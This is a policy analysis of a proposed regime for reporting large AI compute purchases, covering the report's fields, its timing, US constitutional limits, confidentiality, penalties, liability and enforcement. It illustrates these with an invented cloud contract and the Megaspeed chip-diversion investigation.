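| Field | Who reports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Both | Tern Cloud (seller), Larkfield Compute (buyer) |
| Owners | Each for itself | Larkfield AI owns all of Larkfield Compute; one investor holds 30% of Larkfield AI |
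| End customer | Buyer; seller if it knows | Larkfield AI |
| Capacity | Both | 12,000 Nvidia B200 chips on one network; 242 million H100-equivalent chip-hours in the first 12 months |
| Location | Both | One site in Ohio, in a building that a third company owns |
| Start date | Both | 1 August 2028, expected |
| Term | Both | Three years, with an option for a fourth |
| Resale rights | Both | Up to 2,000 chips, with Tern Cloud's consent |
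| Declared use | Buyer | One training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2028, then mostly inference |
| Group's total from all sellers | Buyer | 260 million H100-equivalent chip-hours in the same 12 months |

The capacity figure is 12,000 chips multiplied by 8,760 hours and by 2.3 to convert B200s to H100s. It is well above the lower reporting level and well below the upper one. A buyer above the upper level could also disclose its other sellers, its planned runs over 10²⁶ FLOP, and the shares of its compute used for training and inference in the previous year.

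An authority can check whether the declared use fits the capacity. At 40% utilisation, the planned run would need about 84 million H100-equivalent chip-hours, which all 12,000 chips could provide in roughly four months, so the plan is feasible. But the remaining 158 million chip-hours would be enough for another run nearly twice as large, and "mostly inference" is only a statement of intent. The buyer should have to correct that statement if its plans change.

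The resale field lets the authority know that the end customer may change. If Larkfield resold 2,000 chips, it would be selling about 40 million H100-equivalent chip-hours a year. That exceeds the 7 million at which the proposed scheme requires sellers to report a customer, so Larkfield would have to name the new user.

### Signing, delivery or the start of a run

Months can pass between signing, delivery and the start of a large run, and each date offers the authority something different.

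| Report at | What the authority gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The longest warning | Chips may arrive late or never, and plans may change |
| Delivery | A firm count of chips at a known site | The use is still only a plan |
| Start of a run | The most direct information on training | Only the developer reliably knows the date |

A report at signing and a shorter one at delivery would cover most needs. If Larkfield and Tern sign on Monday 6 March 2028 and have ten working days to report, as under REMIT, their reports are due by 20 March, more than six months before the run. If all the chips arrive on 1 August, the delivery reports are due by 15 August. If only 9,000 arrive, the parties report that number, and the authority learns that the run will probably take longer or start later.

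The developer has to give the notice at the start of a run, because Tern could not be sure what the cluster was being used for. Tern might see a sudden, steady load across the whole cluster, but that could be the planned run, a test or a different model. The notice would add the most in California and New York, which do not already require one.

If both the buyer and the seller reported, the authority could compare their reports and look for omissions. Requiring only one report would be cheaper, but the seller's alone would give the authority a reliable count of chips and little information about their use or the buyer's other purchases. The buyer's report would cover all the fields, but without the seller's, the authority would have no independent check on any of them. REMIT lets one party file for both, which saves work in a market with huge numbers of trades, but doing the same here would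 remove that check.

### Limits under the US Constitution

US law probably allows the government to require nearly everything on this form, but would make it harder to require much more from sellers. Lu examines two constitutional limits, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable government searches and the First Amendment's restrictions on the government's power to compel or silence speech. Her article is a student work, and the courts have not settled how these limits apply to data in the cloud.

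The Fourth Amendment protects information that a person can reasonably expect to stay private. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this did not include the phone numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the phone company, which recorded them for ordinary business reasons. Lu thinks courts would probably treat records of compute purchases and use the same way, but she expects more protection for encrypted training data and models. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because people who carry a phone cannot avoid creating them. Customers who encrypt their data go further by trying to keep it from the provider. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees that encryption alone creates a right to privacy.

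A reporting rule is legally safer if it asks for records that sellers already keep for billing and maintenance. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private company that searches customers' files for its own reasons, but if a law orders the search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government.

Courts applying the First Amendment are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose facts. The usual test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows the government to require disclosure of commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu concludes that a requirement to disclose names, payment details, and the time and computing power a training run used would probably pass this test.

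Courts would probably be less lenient toward a rule that required a seller's opinion about a model. Under the January 2024 cloud proposal, for example, a provider might have had to judge, without seeing a model, whether it could help with cyberattacks and what its developer wanted it for. Lu thinks courts would apply a stricter test to such a duty because the provider's answer would not be purely factual.

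Forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be harder still to defend. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple write software that would bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved whether such an order would compel speech. Lu argues that computer code can express ideas and that cloud companies' encryption reflects their public promises about privacy. Others reply that purely functional code is not protected speech. Even if they are right, a general duty to decrypt is a poor fit for a reporting rule because it would expose every customer's data to learn about a few.

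A seller can record a customer's power use, but classifying the workload, for example as model training, requires an inference that may be wrong. The safer design would have sellers provide the record on request and leave the classification to the authority. The buyer would state the use, since it knows its own plans.

With these limits, the form would show that Larkfield could train a very large model, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. As Lu points out, the information that is easiest to measure and require is not always the information most closely connected with danger. Technology may eventually narrow this gap, because some new chips have protected areas that could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. However, Heim and colleagues say developers have not yet fully tested this use.

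### Who may see the reports

The full reports should go only to the authority and to other agencies with a specific legal need, such as BIS when it investigates an export violation. A statute should also state that filing a report does not breach a confidentiality clause, because many compute contracts contain one. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators receive general usage data on request, while more detailed records stay with the provider unless an investigation or court case requires them. Keeping those records with the provider would also reduce the damage from a breach of the authority's database, which would otherwise show where companies train their most valuable models.

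Publication rules could start from REMIT, which forbids ACER to publish commercially sensitive information and lets it publish only what is unlikely to distort competition. This standard would be harder to meet for compute, which has so few large buyers that even a total for one seller or state could reveal a single contract. The authority could publish national totals after a delay of perhaps a year and withhold any figure that came mostly from one or two companies.

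## Detecting and penalising unreported purchases

An authority needs ways to detect purchases that companies deliberately leave unreported. No country appears to have run a reporting scheme for large compute purchases, so the closest evidence comes from export controls. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US officials have investigated it since 2024 but have not publicly established who used the chips.

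### What Megaspeed bought and who stood behind it

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. On paper, a Singapore company called Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both.

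A supplier that checked only the company register in 2024 would have seen Megaspeed as a local company with a local parent and two local officers. Neither officer was Alice Huang, who gave up her post as managing director in November 2023. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* reports that US officials nevertheless described her as chief executive at the time they interviewed her in June 2025. Singapore's home affairs ministry says she had been one of the company's key controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

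Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 totalling $13.3 billion. That figure overstates what Megaspeed bought because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed the largest hardware orders with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. These orders total about $2.5 billion and cover 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips and about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips. The servers would hold roughly 52,000 chips if each held the usual eight.

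The most prominent customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. A source told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry. A check of Megaspeed's shareholders would not have revealed Apex, even though Apex had a large claim on the company that bought the chips.

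### What investigators have established

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Allegation | What is known |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and there appears to be no court finding. |
| Restricted Nvidia servers reached Shanghai | The server maker Gigabyte traced serial numbers from there to its shipments to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Nobody has publicly shown that Megaspeed sent them on. |
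| Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips remotely | The internal records name Apex as a customer, but not the final users. |
| Alice Huang made false declarations about server purchases | Singapore police found insufficient evidence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. |

US officials also suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it.

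Remote use would not necessarily have been illegal because earlier US rules did not fully cover it, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Whether the 2023 control applied depends partly on BIS's disputed reading of it. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

On 23 November, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can make that judgement about risk without proving that any chip was diverted.

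Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in written testimony on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, five months before Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). The listing and the statement to Bloomberg are not strictly inconsistent, since a company can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, but outsiders heard only the reassurance.

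### Matching reports and tracing chips

The Megaspeed records suggest how much an authority could learn by matching buyers' reports with sellers'. One agreement with Apex adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) for $1.1 billion. A rack of 72 GB300 chips is rated at 180 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so this is exactly the capacity of 249 racks. Speedmatrix had ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres at about $3.2 million each, a plausible price for a whole rack, so Apex was probably reserving those machines. The records also list an order for 2,248 H200 servers and, among the Apex entries, an agreement for 2,248 "computing modules".

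An authority with reports from Aivres and Speedmatrix could have found both matches with a simple search. The larger agreement alone covers computing power equal to about 45,000 H100s, or nearly 400 million chip-hours a year, more than five times the lower reporting level suggested earlier. But Reuters could not confirm which deals the parties carried out, and a match would not have shown whether the machines arrived or who used them. A mismatch is weak evidence too, because honest companies may record different delivery dates or convert chip types differently.

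Matching cannot detect a purchase that neither the buyer nor the seller reports. The next source of evidence is the companies that make the chips and servers, because they know each machine's serial number and first buyer. On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre, based on serial numbers it had found in Chinese documents. Gigabyte traced the system to a Malaysian customer within three days, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not know how the system had reached Shanghai. Manufacturers can quickly trace a serial number to the first buyer, but only after someone has found the machine.

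This happened even though Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers and, according to the company, the racks left for Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026)).

Chips can also report their location. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would have BIS require location tracking for exported chips. Location data could help catch smuggling, but it adds little information about who is buying the compute, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

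### Electricity, inspections and insiders

Electricity use is hard to hide at this scale, but it gives only a rough measure of computing power. Megaspeed's records include a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts at a Malaysian data centre. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could run roughly 64,000 of them. A GB300 chip needs about 2.2 kilowatts, so the site could run only about 44,000, but these would have the 16-bit computing power of 110,000 H100s. Someone who knew the site's exact power but not the type of chip could therefore be wrong about its computing power by around 70%.

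Outside observers also have to estimate a site's power. Epoch AI does this from satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment, together with permits and company statements. This works well for finding large sites and tracking construction, but a finished building may hold few chips, and satellite images do not identify the tenants. A utility's meter readings are better because they show how much power the site actually draws. If they showed a site using 80 megawatts where nobody had reported compute, an authority could ask why.

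An inspector can count machines and read serial numbers, but this only shows what was there on the day of the visit. A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic article retelling a New York Times investigation. Officials worried that the boxes might be shipped elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no conclusive proof, and delays between delivery and installation are often innocent. A second, unannounced visit would have been more informative than the first.

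Insiders know much more than outsiders can observe. Reuters learned of the Apex agreements from internal documents, two years after US officials began investigating. A compute law should therefore protect employees who report a hidden contract, including those in purchasing and finance. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so a purchasing manager might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Rewards would also help. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. However, insider reports arrive by chance, and some come from people with a grudge.

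Lenders are a less obvious source, as they usually register their claim on a borrower's equipment so that other creditors cannot take it. Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise finance, much of it at the Shanghai site. Malaysian filings disclosed Apex's claim on Speedmatrix. An authority could routinely search such registers for chips, though it would miss purchases that companies made with their own money.

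Audits work best on companies the authority already knows. An auditor can check a developer's compute reports against its payments to cloud companies and ask about any seller missing from the reports. Payments made by an undisclosed affiliate, or in shares, are harder to find.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

None of the laws in force fines a company simply for failing to report a compute purchase. They do penalise related failures, and a legislature could use those penalties as models. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue conceals a $3 billion contract, and each law's maximum penalty applies once.

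| Law | Maximum penalty | In the example | Share of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million | 2% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.03% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million to $3 million | 0.03% to 0.1% |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably similar to the other two states | Probably a few million dollars at most | Probably about 0.1% or less |
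| US export controls (civil) | About $370,000 or twice the value, whichever is higher | $6 billion, if the $3 billion were an unlicensed chip shipment | 200% |

The export figures come from Mondaq, which adds that a criminal case can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also fine them for misleading answers to its questions and order a model off the market.

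The value of the contract is not what a company gains by hiding it, because the company pays for the chips either way. It gains whatever the report would have cost. A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from not reporting

BIS estimated in 2024 that the paperwork would take 333 hours a year, which would cost about $67,000 at $200 an hour. With a one-in-four chance of detection, even California's $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000, more than skipping the paperwork would save.

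Secrecy can be worth much more. If a report led to safety tests that delayed a release by a month, the developer in the example might lose $50 million. The EU's fine, with an expected cost of $15 million at the same odds, would be too small, and the state fines would hardly matter. Only the export penalty would be large enough. A new lab with billions from investors and no revenue would be even harder to deter. Its EU fine could not exceed €15 million, and California could not fine it under SB 53, whose fines apply only to large frontier developers.

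A compute law could base the fine on the contract's value and the length of the delay. If the fine were 1% of the contract's annual value for each month of delay, the buyer in a five-year, $3 billion contract would owe $6 million a month. Fines under US merger law also grow with time, by more than $50,000 for each day that a company fails to comply.

American courts may strike down very large fines for failing to report a purchase. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had not reported that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country. The Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be grossly disproportionate, since the money was lawful and he had only failed to report it. A fine of twice the contract's value would face the same objection if the purchase was legal. A fine of a few percent should be safer, particularly where the company deliberately hid the contract.

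### Who should be liable, and for what

Each party should be liable for the parts of the report that it can verify itself. Making only sellers liable would give an authority fewer companies to pursue, but a seller may not know the end customer, and Megaspeed's filings show that a seller can be as obscure as a buyer. The buyer may be a shell company with no money to pay a fine, so a parent company should have to pay if its subsidiary cannot.

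Under strict liability, an authority has to prove only that the report was missing or wrong. According to Mondaq, most US export controls apply strict liability for civil penalties, and intent makes the penalty heavier. The alternative is to require proof that the company knew. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most often when his committee questioned Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Mast called this wilful blindness, but the head of a very large company could equally have been answering honestly. A law that requires proof of knowledge makes an authority spend years finding out which explanation is true.

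Strict liability is unfair to a seller whose customer lied convincingly. As a compromise, a company could be strictly liable, with modest fines, for misreporting facts in its own records, such as the number of chips it delivered. A seller that reported a false end customer would face larger fines only if it knew the report was false or failed to follow up on warning signs.

The remote access rule already treats a data centre's failure to answer questions as a sign of restricted use. A reporting law could similarly presume that a company which ignores the authority's questions has bought more than the reporting threshold. This presumption would be less harsh than the one in export controls, because the company would only have to file a report or show that it bought less. It could still penalise a company whose own country forbids it to answer, so the company should be able to explain this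 before a fine begins.

Reduced penalties for voluntary disclosure make sense because detection is uncertain. They would also help new managers who discover that their predecessors had hidden a contract. But a developer might keep quiet until its training run is over and then disclose the purchase to get the reduced penalty. The law could address this by waiving the fine for disclosures in the first 30 days, halving it for the next 60 and offering no reduction once the authority has asked about the purchase.

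The strongest power a reporting authority could have is to stop supply. At the October price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the 12,000 B200s in Larkfield's invented contract provide about $1.8 million worth of compute a day, so a single day's suspension would cost more than California's maximum fine for one violation. Suspension would also work against a lab without revenue. But it can interrupt hospitals or other customers that depend on the developer's models, and it punishes the company before a court has ruled. The authority should probably be able to block only new deliveries, and only after a company has refused to answer, with a quick appeal available. It would have to rely on fines against a company that already has all its chips.

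### Sellers and buyers in different countries

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, months after the US Commerce Department had opened its own case, but the ministry says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a check at the company. Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* notes that the check was voluntary.

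Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it was investigating whether companies had made false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. It needed foreign records to prove where the servers ended up. One supplier, the American company Supermicro, gave "limited cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore says it repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help from September 2025 and received little. Its account suggests that one country may lack evidence partly because another did not share information.

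Prosecutors can sometimes use fraud law against unreported purchases. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would go (Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*). But this kind of charge requires a lie to the supplier, so it doesn't cover a purchase in which both parties knew the truth and told nobody.

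A country's powers over foreign companies can also be uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, argues that the Megaspeed listing leaves out the usual extension to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS replies that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made, as Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports.

The simplest approach is to require a full report from any party within the law's jurisdiction. If an American developer rents from a Malaysian company, the developer would report both sides of the deal and attach the contract. The EU already makes most foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the Union, and a compute law could require the same of foreign sellers. When both parties are abroad, an authority depends on agreements with other governments. These would need to cover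 serial numbers, customs records and customer names, and set a deadline for replies. Countries that earn a lot from data centres may be reluctant to sign.

### The authority's staff and budget

Checking the reports would take few people. Suppose 50 buyers each sign four large contracts a year, and both parties report each contract at signing and again at delivery. That makes 800 reports a year. If each report takes two working days to check, eight full-time employees could check them all.

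Investigations need far more staff and money. The Megaspeed case involves contracts in at least four countries, and US agencies have worked on it for two years. An authority would need engineers who understand clusters, accountants, lawyers, and investigators who can travel. Forty people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year. A one-time fee of 0.01% on contracts equal to CoreWeave's latest backlog would cover about one year of that. For comparison, BIS had about $191 million in 2024 for all its work on export controls.

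More money would not ensure that the authority uses its powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Before the Megaspeed listing, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters found that it had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks while the administration tried to avoid a dispute with Beijing. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the new remote access rule also leaves open how BIS will measure whether enforcement succeeds.

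A reporting authority would be easier to hold to account if it published a few figures each year, such as how many reports arrived late, how many mismatches it found and how long it took to resolve them. It could do this without naming any company. Publishing these figures would at least let legislators tell whether an authority that found no hidden purchases had looked for them.
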